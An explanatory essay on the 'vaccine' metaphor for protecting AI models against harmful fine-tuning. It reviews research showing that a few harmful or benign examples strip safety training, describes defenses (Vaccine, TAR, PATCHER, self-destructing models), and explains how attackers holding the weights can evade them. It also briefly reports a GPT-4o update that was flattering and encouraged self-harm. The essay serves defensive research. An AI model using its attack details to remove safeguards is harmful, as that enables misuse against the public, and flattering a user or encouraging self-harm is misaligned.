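# Vaccine comparisons for AI models and attackers who control the training

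## Vaccines, safety training and fine-tuning

Researchers speak of vaccinating or immunizing an AI model against misuse when they treat it before release so that later harmful training fails or takes much longer. The comparison is weak in one respect, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain the part that protects it. How much that matters depends on what a vaccine does in a body and on where a model's protection is located.

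A vaccine contains a weakened or inactive part of a disease-causing organism or, in newer vaccines, the blueprint for making such a part. The World Health Organization (WHO) explains in *How do vaccines work?* that this does not cause the disease, but the immune system responds much as it would to the real organism. The body makes antibodies and memory cells, and the memory cells survive to produce antibodies faster if the real organism arrives later. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Perspectives on the Development of Immune Memory Associated with Vaccination* that this memory lasts years to decades. WHO also notes that no vaccine protects everyone. By the time of an infection, the dose is usually long gone, and protection depends on the person's own immune system, which is still active and making new antibodies.

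A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including some that could do harm. They then train it further on example answers and human ratings so that it responds helpfully and refuses harmful requests. This further stage includes safety training. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a separate component.

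Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights. A school might fine-tune a model on its own lessons to get a better tutor. Safety training is usually fine-tuning too, so a later round of fine-tuning can undo it.

People outside the developer can fine-tune a model in two ways. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, and change them on their own computers. With a fine-tuning service, the developer keeps the weights. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer builds a set of examples, uploads it, starts a training job and evaluates the result. In early 2024, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as offering such customization or planning to. OpenAI has since begun to close its service.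 Existing active customers can start new training jobs only through January 6, 2027, according to a company notice that a customer quoted in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

A developer that runs the training can inspect the examples, add its own and test the result before anyone uses it. It can't do this when someone else trains a copy of the weights on their own computer. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can remove the safeguards of open-weight models quickly and cheaply.

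### How fine-tuning became a safety problem

Until 2023, most safety work dealt with users who could prompt a model but not change its weights. Several research groups then showed, at about the same time, that a little fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards. The best-known demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests they had written, in 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share of answers with the worst grade.

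Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the share of its answers graded most harmful from 1.8% to 88.8%, and cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%. The developers had used thousands or millions of examples in their safety training.

The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had not simply memorized ten bad answers. In a Stanford HAI brief, members of the same team conclude that the fine-tuning took away a general tendency to refuse and exposed behavior that was already there. Qi and colleagues read the result as a sign that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". Later work fits that reading. According to studies reviewed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training is fragile because it mostly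 affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a small fraction of the weights.

Screening the training data did not help much. OpenAI's checks at the time did not block the harmful examples. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no overtly harmful content, and none of the screening tools they tried flagged them. Training on these ten examples raised the share of answers given the worst grade to as high as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

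The paper's subtitle refers to its finding that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the customer means no harm. The team fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. After Alpaca, the share of answers given the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. These effects are much smaller than those of the deliberate attacks, but a company that fine-tunes a model for customer support has no reason to look for them.

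One countermeasure in the same paper partly worked. When the researchers added 100 examples of safe behavior to 100 harmful ones, 23.0% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses received the worst grade, compared with 91.8% without the safe examples. That was still more than ten times the original 1.8%, and only the party running the training can apply this countermeasure.

The problem persists in models newer than those of 2023. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026) tested models that initially answered none of the harmful test requests, an attack success rate of 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the rate was above 52%, even when the researchers chose the examples that conflicted least with the safety training. The size of the effect varies. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested many attacks and defenses under the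 same conditions. They found that harmless examples alone could compromise safety, but that success depended heavily on the model.

### Where the medical words came from

The word "immunize" entered this line of work through image generators. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, wanted to stop people from fine-tuning an open-weight image model to copy a living artist's style or produce sexual content. Earlier defenses relied on artists to alter their pictures invisibly before posting them, so that a model would learn poorly from them. Zheng and Yeh proposed that whoever releases the model should "immunize" it instead, by finding weights from which fine-tuning on the unwanted material works poorly while fine-tuning on other material still works. They proposed this because models from which other researchers had erased a style could relearn it after a short round of fine-tuning.

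In February 2024, *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) extended the vaccine comparison to language models. It addresses fine-tuning services, where a customer may slip some harmful examples into an otherwise ordinary upload. The method changes only the safety training, which the developer does once for all customers. It trains the model to keep its safe answers while artificial disturbances are added to its internal signals. Unlike in the tests by Qi and colleagues, purely harmless uploads did little to break the safeguards. A follow-up, *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), aimed to do the same with less computer memory.

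In the same month, Rosati and colleagues (2024) gave the metaphor a definition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They call a model immunized if it meets a set of conditions, chiefly that harmful training never succeeds or requires more resources than the attacker has. Their framework covers both attackers who hold the weights and customers of a fine-tuning service. It assumes that the model is already safe at release and addresses only how to keep it safe, much as a preventive vaccine is given to people who are not yet ill. The later version of *Vaccine* cites these conditions as its guide, and Li and colleagues now use "immunization" for a class of defenses that developers apply before fine-tuning begins.

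In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) use "vaccine" differently, to mean protection against misinformation, and take the medical comparison more literally than anyone above. Developers usually filter false claims out of training data. Raza and colleagues put some back in, each marked as false and paired with a correction, and call these "vaccine doses". The idea comes from psychology, where experiments since 1961 have suggested that people resist a misleading argument better if they have already met a weak version of it together with its rebuttal.

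In the main experiment, four open-weight models were fine-tuned on 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science, collected from fact-checkers, and 30,609 truthful question-and-answer pairs. The false claims made up 5% of the material. On 200 unseen false claims, the models' average rejection rate rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and general knowledge hardly changed.

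In one further experiment, a model that had received only health claims rejected 84.2% of false health claims, but 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. The two lower figures are well above the 45.8% average for untreated models, but the comparison is rough because that average comes from a different mix of claims. In another experiment, raising the dose from 5% to 20% in one model increased its rejection rate from 79.0% to 85.0% and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 2.7 points. Raza and colleagues recommend a dose of 5–10%. They also expect models to need "boosters" as new falsehoods appear, and they worry that a heavily treated model might refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

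None of these experiments includes later harmful training. Raza and colleagues treat a model and then test it on claims and questions without changing its weights further. Zheng and Yeh, Huang and colleagues, and Rosati and colleagues study what happens when somebody changes the weights. In this literature, "immunization" can therefore mean either exposing a model to a labeled or weakened form of a harm so that it rejects the harm in use, or making its weights hard to retrain. Success at one is no evidence of success at the other. A model that rejects 76% of false claims might lose that ability after a few dozen contrary examples. A model that is very hard to retrain might still repeat every falsehood it had already learned.

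### Matching the parts

The table lists the elements of vaccination and their nearest counterparts under each meaning. "Unclear" means that a counterpart is missing or debatable.

| Vaccination | Exposure to labeled falsehoods | Weights that are hard to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Host:** a person | The model | The model |
| **Pathogen:** a virus, bacterium or other germ | False claims and the phrasing that makes them persuasive | Harmful training examples. *Unclear:* much of the harmful ability may already be in the weights |
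| **Vaccine dose:** a weakened or inactive part of the germ | False claims with a "false" label and a correction | *Unclear:* artificial disturbances for Huang and colleagues, rehearsals of the unwanted fine-tuning for Zheng and Yeh |
| **Immune memory:** cells that persist and respond faster next time | A trained tendency to reject similar claims | *Unclear:* a starting point from which harmful training goes badly, with nothing that responds |
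| **Infection:** the germ enters the body | A user's question that contains or invites a falsehood | Harmful fine-tuning. *Unclear:* it rewrites the weights that hold the protection |

The comparison in the middle column holds up fairly well. The dose fits least well, because the false claim itself has not been weakened and safety depends entirely on the label. Raza and colleagues warn that "immunization becomes poison" without clear labels.

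The comparison in the right-hand column is weaker, starting with the pathogen. A virus brings its own genes into the body, whereas ten training examples add very little to a model. If Stanford HAI's reading is correct, they mainly release what the first stage of training had already put there. An autoimmune disease might be a closer match than an infection.

Immune memory is an even worse fit, because memory cells recognize a germ and then act on it, while a fine-tuned model can recognize a harmful request and still comply. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports on three models that take spoken input. After fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The models' internal signals still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the models had largely stopped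 refusing.

The last row matters most. A user's question leaves a model's weights unchanged, so any protection they hold remains for the next question. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and a person who has downloaded them also decides what the training consists of. The main objection to the vaccine comparison stems from that control over the training.

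## The argument that control of training breaks the comparison

The objection concerns who controls the defense once it is in place. Different authors have made parts of it, most of them while writing about open-weight models in general. As an argument against the vaccine comparison, it runs as follows:

1. A vaccine protects a person because the person's own defenses keep running after the dose, and a germ cannot rewrite them at will.
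2. The defenses of an immunized open-weight model are numbers in its weights, and an attacker who has downloaded the model can change those numbers.
3. Protection inside the weights therefore lasts only as long as the attacker leaves it alone or fails to undo it.

Hardly anyone disputes that the attacker can change the model's weights. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why defenses against malicious fine-tuning wear off, assumes an attacker who chooses the training examples, the training goal, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and the size and number of the adjustments. According to *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, someone who holds the weights can also change the model's architecture and how it produces answers.

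People who work on immunization know this, and Rosati and colleagues begin with it. Their "Vulnerability Argument" is that "if its safety guards can easily be removed the model is fundamentally unsafe", however well it behaves in ordinary use. They conclude that developers should invest in defenses that are hard to remove. In a forum post about *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, they draw the parallel with infectious disease themselves and concentrate on the case in which the defender can act only before release. Both sides therefore agree about the attacker's access but disagree about whether removal has to be easy.

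### Editing, private attempts and recall

Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that open-weight models can be "modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly". Each of these three properties contributes something different to the argument, so they shouldn't be reduced to the single fact that the attacker has the weights.

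The attacker can edit the defense, which is all Premise 2 requires. The editing can even happen before fine-tuning begins, and *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who alter the released weights at that stage. Many immunization methods look for starting weights from which harmful training goes badly, but an attacker who changes the weights first can start training from a different point. Safeguards outside the weights, such as a filter that checks answers, are even easier to remove, because the user can choose not to run them.

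The attacker can also try in private, as often as time and money allow. Someone who ruins one copy of a model can start again with a fresh one, and nobody else learns of the failure. A defense that stops 99 attempts out of 100 would be very good for a service that closes an account after its second suspicious upload, but it would give little protection against someone who can run a hundred attempts at home. Casper and colleagues point out that a company that offers a model only through its own service can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. A company can't monitor downloaded copies this way.

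Finally, the developer of an open-weight model can't recall it or send a booster. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work. Doctors give vaccine boosters, and manufacturers change the flu vaccine as the virus changes. A developer can publish a better-protected version of an open-weight model, but an attacker has no reason to install it.

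An attacker can have some of these three advantages without the others. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights, but not in private, and the developer can withdraw the result. A thief who steals the weights of a closed model gets all three advantages. The ability to change the weights is the most important, because the other two matter only if attackers could find an edit that defeats the defense. If such an edit exists, private attempts make it more likely that someone will find it, and the lack of a recall makes the first success permanent.

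### Diseases that damage the defenses

Premise 1, about vaccines, is too strong because some diseases attack the immune system. Measles is the best-measured case. *Measles virus infection diminishes preexisting antibodies that offer protection from other pathogens* (Mina, Kula and colleagues, 2019) compared blood taken from 77 unvaccinated Dutch children before and after they caught measles, testing for antibodies to most of the viruses known to infect people and to some bacteria. The children lost between 11% and 73% of the range of antibodies they had before. The median loss was 40% after severe measles and 33% after mild measles, while children and adults who had not caught measles kept about 90% over similar or longer periods.

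The total amount of antibodies in the children's blood did not change, so measuring only the total would have missed the damage. Four infected macaques lost an average of 40% to 60% of their earlier range of antibodies and had not recovered it five months later. *On invariant T cells and measles* describes the effect as a "reset" of the body's defenses to their default. This sounds much like what ten harmful examples did to the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

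HIV does more lasting harm. It infects and depletes CD4 T cells, which help direct the rest of the immune response, and treatment does not fully repair the damage. Kießling, Cole and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic inflammation degrades CD4 T cell immunity to prior vaccines*, compared 33 people being treated for HIV with 34 people without it. All had been immune to measles and tetanus since childhood, and treatment had reduced HIV to undetectable levels. When they exposed blood cells to material from the measles virus, the share of T cells that responded was two to six times lower in the group with HIV. The difference for tetanus was smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

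A stem-cell transplant comes closest to deliberate editing. Doctors destroy the patient's bone marrow, usually to treat a blood cancer, and replace it with the patient's own stored stem cells or a donor's. A donor's cells give the patient a new immune system, as *Humoral immunity after hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* explains. According to CDC's *Altered Immunocompetence*, transplant patients gradually lose the immune memory from earlier vaccines, and their antibody levels fall over one to four years unless they are revaccinated.

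These cases show that immune memory is physical and that a disease or a doctor can erase it, but not that a germ has the kind of control an attacker has over a model. The measles virus infects memory cells whatever they remember, and it cannot control what replaces them. It even leaves survivors with lifelong immunity to measles, as *Three paradoxical paradigms of measles virus* notes. An attacker with the weights can aim for the opposite result, a model that has lost only its resistance to the attacker's own requests. So premise 1 holds in a weaker form, since a germ may destroy part of the defense but cannot redesign it to its own advantage.

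Measles also provides the best biological counterargument. The measles vaccine works even though the virus destroys immune memory. Mina and colleagues found no comparable loss among 33 children who received the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A defense can therefore be useful against an attacker capable of destroying it, provided that it stops the attacker early enough.

The word "stops" is the difficulty, because nothing in fine-tuning is comparable to the antibodies and memory cells that act in a vaccinated child while the infection is still small. The training program runs the model to calculate its errors, but no answer the model gives can halt the program. Immunized weights may be arranged so that each adjustment achieves little, but that makes them more like thick skin than an immune response, and the attacker can keep adjusting them.

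Comparing the model to a patient with HIV or a transplant doesn't work either, because doctors don't rely on these patients' old vaccinations. CDC recommends repeat doses after a transplant. It advises doctors to treat patients as unvaccinated if they received a vaccine during immunosuppressive therapy or in the two weeks before it, and to vaccinate them again once their immune systems have recovered. It also recommends vaccinating the people they live with. These measures depend on someone who still has access to the patient and wants the patient to stay well. An attacker who downloads a model controls its training, much as a doctor controls a patient's treatment, but wants the attack to succeed.

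### Copy protection, intruders and clocks

Computer security has its own comparisons for this situation, and some of them fit better.

With copy protection, the customer is also the attacker. A film company sells an encrypted disc, but the customer's player must contain the key to play it, so the customer has both the encrypted film and the key. The writer Cory Doctorow argued against such systems in a June 2004 talk to Microsoft's research group (*Microsoft Research DRM talk*; DRM stands for digital rights management, the industry's term for copy protection).

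*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* raises the idea of using cryptography to prevent unauthorized changes to a model's weights. The problem is that an open-weight model has to run on the attacker's computer. Encryption can protect the files on a stolen laptop only if the thief doesn't have the key, but anyone who downloads a model needs everything required to run it. If the attacker's computer can read the weights to run the model, the attacker can probably copy them into an unprotected version.

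Comparing a model to an encrypted disc overstates the attacker's advantage in one respect. The disc contains the whole film, and the key unlocks all of it. A model that has only learned to refuse is in much the same state, because it still has the harmful knowledge. But if the model never learned the dangerous material, the attacker has to supply it.

A computer that an intruder controls is a blunter comparison. According to one of Microsoft's "10 Immutable Laws of Security", written in 2000, if an intruder can alter your computer's operating system, "it's not your computer anymore". According to another, the same is true if the intruder has unrestricted physical access. On its developer blog, Microsoft (2020) discusses an intruder who starts a computer from a different operating system and replaces files on the disk, and notes that Windows can't be expected to protect the computer when it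 isn't running.

This analogy captures something the vaccine comparison leaves out, that a good defense can be inactive at the moment of the attack. It is less helpful about the effort and risk involved. Replacing a file is quick and the result is certain, while retraining a model takes examples, computing and some skill, and may make the model worse at everything else. The analogy also doesn't fit people who download open-weight models, since they are the models' rightful users rather than victims, and most of them mean no harm.

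A forum post on safeguards and biological risk, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, offers a third comparison. It likens making a model resist tampering to designing a clock's gears so that somebody with the clock and a toolkit cannot make it show a certain number. This is probably the closest of the three to a defense inside the weights. The clock has no separate lock or secret to protect it, so the same gears have to keep time and resist being reset, just as the same weights have to answer ordinary questions and resist harmful training.

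The post adds that a clockmaker normally knows more about clocks than the person tampering with one, but that AI developers' similar advantage over attackers is shrinking. Models are getting better at the engineering needed to retrain other models, so an attacker with a capable AI assistant needs less expertise, and the remaining obstacle is mostly expense.

### Impossible, or only more expensive

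The premises can seem to support either the strong conclusion that immunization is impossible or the weak one that it can only increase the resources an attack requires.

Rosati and colleagues define two levels of resistance that make the difference between the strong and weak conclusions exact. Let *t* be the number of steps of harmful training, *f(t)* the harmfulness of the model after those steps, and *φ* the most harmfulness the defender will accept. Under **strong resistance**, *f(t) ≤ φ* for every *t*. Under **weak resistance**, *f(t) ≤ φ* only up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to make as large as possible. Under both conclusions, weak resistance is the most that the developer of a released model can get. The strong conclusion treats anything less than strong resistance as failure, while the weak conclusion leaves open how useful weak resistance is.

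The strong conclusion is trivially true for an attacker with unlimited money and data, who could overwrite every number in the file and train a new model from nothing. Such an attacker would not need the download, so *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* treats the cost of training from scratch as a ceiling beyond which more resistance has no value. The practical ceiling may be lower, because fine-tuning needs only the material relevant to the misuse, while training from scratch involves a great deal of other text. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also leaves out attackers who can afford to train from scratch, and suggests controls on computing power for them instead.

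The interesting version of the strong conclusion is that an attacker can always undo immunization with far fewer resources than training a new model would take. The three premises do not establish this. They establish that the attacker can change any number in the model, but not that the attacker can work out which changes to make. Someone who holds an encrypted message can likewise change every character in it without getting any closer to reading it. A model differs from the message because it has to stay useful to the attacker, and usually trainable too, which can help the attacker find the right changes. It would take a proof to settle whether that help is always enough, and premise 3 allows for either answer with the words "or fails to undo it".

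Experiments so far fit the weak conclusion. Li, Wang and colleagues tested four immunization methods, mainly on image models, using attacks that each differed in one feature from the attack the defender had prepared for. In many cases the immunized model relearned the unwanted ability nearly as well as an untreated one. They conclude that existing immunization methods cannot reliably protect models, which leaves open whether other methods could.

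*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a newer method for language models and similarly concludes that it "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". The method clearly reduced harmfulness in many tests, but harmfulness rose when the training went on longer or made larger adjustments. Two earlier defenses, TAR and RepNoise, ended with similar harmfulness scores under the strongest attacks. Casper and colleagues state the weak conclusion outright: enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defense can only hope to make the work onerous enough.

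One kind of defense has no medical counterpart. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so in the terms of *A Few Steps Further*, a defense also succeeds if harmful training leaves the model incoherent or useless. A vaccine that did this to people would be a disaster, but immunizing a model is mostly meant to protect other people, and a ruined copy harms nobody. This gives the defender another way to succeed, but premise 3 still applies, because the numbers that produce the collapse are in the same file and the attacker can go back to a fresh copy after each collapse.

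Even if the weak conclusion is accepted, it is unclear whether the added difficulty for attackers is worth having. Defenders of copy protection used to say that it only had to be a speed bump that slowed down average people. Doctorow replied that average people never have to break it, because they can search for a copy that someone more skilled has already unlocked. The same could happen if someone alters a model and shares it. If so, what matters is how hard the alteration is for the most capable person willing to publish the result, since everyone else can download it. The added difficulty is more useful against attackers who need something unusual that nobody has shared, or who want to keep their work secret.

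### Accidental and deliberate removal

The argument so far concerns attackers, but many people who weaken a model's safeguards do it by accident, by fine-tuning on the kind of harmless data that Qi and colleagues tested.

A company that trains a model to answer questions about parcels has as much control over the training as an attacker would, but doesn't use it against the defense. It picks ordinary examples and settings, and stops when the model answers well enough. It does not study the immunization method, edit the weights to get around it or try again because the model still refuses to help with a crime. It would probably be glad to test the safeguards afterward if it had a simple way to do so. Under Premise 3, protection lasts as long as the attacker leaves it alone, and here nobody wants to remove it.

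The vaccine comparison is therefore much stronger for accidental harm, since most infections are also accidental. A defense that wears off slowly under ordinary fine-tuning could prevent a lot of unintended harm even if a determined attacker could remove it in an afternoon. But a good result with harmless training data is no evidence of protection against attackers, so a developer who reports that safeguards "survive fine-tuning" needs to say whether the fine-tuning was meant to remove them.

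Some people fall between the two groups because they remove a defense on purpose but mean no harm. Immunization can make a model harder to train for legitimate tasks as well, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* warns that this would create strong social pressure to undo the defense. Rosati and colleagues therefore include "trainability" among their conditions, meaning that an immunized model should learn harmless tasks about as quickly as an untreated one. They call the condition optional, since a model that nobody can train would still resist attackers. But it may matter more in practice, because if immunization gets in the way of ordinary work, a frustrated engineer could well be the first to publish a method for removing it, and attackers could then use the same method.

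## The view that immunization only has to make attacks expensive

People who defend immunization usually grant that an attacker can change any weight in a released model. They reply that some vaccinated people still fall ill, but doctors keep vaccinating because vaccines greatly reduce the number who do. A defense inside the weights could likewise be worth having even though a rich enough attacker could undo it. On this view, the defense succeeds if undoing it costs more than the attacker can spend.

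The argument then depends on prices. An attacker pays for computing, harmful examples, skill, and every failed attempt, and can compare the total with the price of getting the same ability another way.

### Self-destructing models

The idea predates the medical terms for it. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed that a released model should stay useful for its developer's intended tasks, while adapting it to a harmful task should take so much data, computing and skill that "an adversary would rather start from scratch". They call this task blocking. They assumed that attackers would eventually get the weights, and a later version of the paper cites Meta's Llama, which leaked online although Meta had restricted access to it.

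For an attacker who is short of data, they measure the advantage of having the model like this:

*advantage(n) = best result from the released model with n examples − best result from a random model with n examples*

A random model has the same structure but random weights, so it has learned nothing. If the advantage is zero or less, the download gives the attacker no head start. For an attacker with plenty of data, the paper proposes measuring how much computing the download saves, but it does not test this.

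Their experiment used short professional biographies, each labeled with the person's profession and gender. The model was supposed to remain good at identifying professions but become useless for identifying gender, which stood in for a government's attempt to pick out members of a minority. With the original texts, even a randomly initialized model identified gender with more than 90% accuracy after ten examples. No defense can make a task hard to learn if a model can learn it that easily from scratch, so the team replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" to make gender harder to identify.

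The method rehearses the attack before release. Each round has three steps:

1. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task, as an attacker would.
2. The developer measures how well the copy now performs that task.
3. The developer adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would have ended worse, while training it to keep doing the wanted task.

Researchers call this meta-learning because it trains a model to be a better starting point for further training, or in this case a worse one. After 50,000 rounds on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, Henderson and colleagues let a simulated attacker try 50 combinations of settings. The attacker did about as badly as with a random model, regardless of the number of examples. A simpler method that tried to remove the gender information without rehearsing any fine-tuning had no visible effect. Rehearsing only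 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough against attackers who took up to 1,000 steps.

The result is encouraging, but it comes from a tiny model and a single pair of tasks, and the team presents it as a first step. They warn against overconfidence and expect attackers to find ways around some of these defenses. They also note that an attacker could reset part of the network to escape the block. This would discard some of the expensive training that made the model worth downloading, so it would still add to the attacker's costs.

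One of their remarks about restricted access also applies to immunization. If somebody else releases an equally capable model without restrictions, attackers can use that one. Making a defense more expensive to undo therefore helps only until switching to the best unprotected alternative becomes cheaper. A developer that immunizes its model while its competitors don't will achieve little unless its model is clearly better than theirs.

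### Four conditions for an immunized model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* turns the idea of cost into a definition. It measures the attacker's training budget in steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Write *M(t)* for the untreated model after *t* steps of fine-tuning and *M′(t)* for the immunized one. Let *f* measure harmfulness and *g* measure performance on harmless tasks. Rosati and colleagues then set four conditions:

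1. Resistance, in the strong or the weak form described earlier. With *H* as the harmful training material, *f(M′(t), H)* stays at or below the defender's limit *φ* either for every *t* or for as many steps as possible.
2. Stability. *g(M′(0), R) ≈ g(M(0), R)*. Before anyone fine-tunes it, the immunized model does about as well as the untreated one on a set *R* of harmless reference tasks.
3. Generalization. A model that the defender immunized with harmful examples *H₁* also resists training on other harmful examples *H₂*, where the two sets have no example in common. The examples may come from the same domain or, in a harder version, from different ones, such as insults and dangerous instructions.
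4. Trainability. *min g(M′(t₁), S) ≈ min g(M(t₂), S)*, with *|t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε*. Here *g* is an error, so lower is better. Both models can learn a harmless skill *S* about equally well, and the numbers of steps they need differ by no more than a small tolerance *ε*.

The weak resistance condition expresses the economic view, and the other conditions rule out trivial ways of meeting it. A model that answers everything with gibberish resists harmful training perfectly but fails the stability condition. A model that resists only the examples its developer used fails the generalization condition, and an attacker will almost always use different ones.

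How strict the standard is depends on where the defender sets *φ*. Rosati and colleagues suggest setting it to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before the attack. A looser standard would require only that the immunized model end up less harmful than an untreated model after the same attack. They consider this a useful research goal but don't think meeting it should count as a defense. The distinction is easy to miss because papers usually promote a new method by how far it beats older ones.

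The framework's creators acknowledge that it has limits. It covers only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. It leaves out direct editing of the weights and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of examples, though anyone who holds the weights can use either. In their own tests, Li and colleagues found that a defense built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another. The framework also leaves the defender to decide what counts as harm, which people disagree about. Immunizing a model requires a collection of harmful examples, which could help attackers if it became public.

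### What a step costs

Steps are convenient to count, but attackers pay in time and money. Suppose that each step takes 3 seconds on the attacker's computer:

| Steps needed | Time at 3 seconds a step |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 minute |
| 500 | 25 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | about 35 days |

A defense that raises the number of training steps an attack needs from 20 to 500 makes the attack take 25 times as long, but it adds almost no protection, because anyone willing to wait a minute for a harmful model will probably wait 25. Raising the number to a million would deter a person with one computer and a passing interest, but it might not deter a criminal group that can rent faster hardware. Knowing how many times longer an attack takes is therefore of little use without also knowing how long it took originally and what resources the attacker has.

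Failed attempts can take an attacker more time than the successful one. An attacker who needs 50 tries of 500 steps each to find settings that work will spend 25,000 steps, or about 21 hours. This supports defenses that only make harmful training unreliable. But the attacker can run several tries at once on different machines, and the search only has to succeed once. If the attacker then publishes the settings, the next person needs only 500 steps, or about 25 minutes.

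### Rehearsing attacks on language models

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the examples. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Immunization methods for language models differ mainly in how much of this process the defender simulates in advance.

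Of these methods, Vaccine (Huang et al., 2024) simulates the least of an attack during training. The developer takes a harmful request with a safe answer, finds the small disturbance to the model's internal signals, up to a fixed size, that most raises the loss on that answer, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss while the disturbance is present. The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning shifts these signals, so a model that answers safely despite such shifts should keep doing so for longer. However, a real attack can shift the signals well beyond the fixed size used in training.

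TAR, another 2024 method, simulates actual fine-tuning attacks. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes it as an improved version of Henderson and colleagues' method, adapted to large language models. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for a few dozen steps, and measures at intervals how well the copy still prefers safe answers. The developer then adjusts the original using these measurements and an extra term that preserves its ordinary abilities. The simulated attacks rotate through several settings. Each adjustment requires a new simulated attack, which takes a lot of computation, so simulating long attacks soon becomes impractical.

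*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which cuts the expense by using each simulated attack many times:

1. Starting from the current weights *θ*, the developer fine-tunes a copy on harmful examples for 300 steps.
2. The developer subtracts the old weights from the new ones. The difference, *δ*, gives the distance and direction in which the attack moved each weight.
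3. The developer trains the original on safe answers for 1,000 steps, using the same *δ* throughout, to minimize *α·L(θ+δ) + (1−α)·L(θ)*.
4. The developer discards *δ*, simulates a new attack on the improved model and starts again, for 15 rounds in all.

*L(θ)* is the loss on safe answers with the weights unchanged, and *L(θ+δ)* is the loss on the same answers after adding the attack's changes. The number *α* sets the balance between the two losses, and the researchers chose 0.5. At 1, training leaves out the loss for the unattacked model, and the resulting model was sometimes incoherent.

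Using the same *δ* for 1,000 steps is an approximation, because the weights change in the meantime and a fresh attack would take a slightly different path. Renewing *δ* more often takes more computing but gave better protection in one test. The attack success rate was 18.2% when the researchers renewed *δ* every 1,000 steps and 8.8% when they renewed it every 200.

PATCHER gave little protection when its rehearsal used simulated attacks of 50 steps. Protection improved quickly as the researchers lengthened the attacks to 300 steps, and only slowly after that. The 16 steps that had been enough for BERT-tiny were evidently too few for larger models.

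### PATCHER in its developers' tests

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, small by current standards. The researchers started from a version without safety training, taught it to follow instructions and then applied each defense separately. The attack used 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 school mathematics problems, ran for 2,000 steps and could change every weight. Another model, Qwen3-Max, graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

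The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, for three sources of harmful training examples. Each figure is the average of five runs.

| Defense | BeaverTails examples | PKU-SafeRLHF examples | Toxic-DPO examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
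| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

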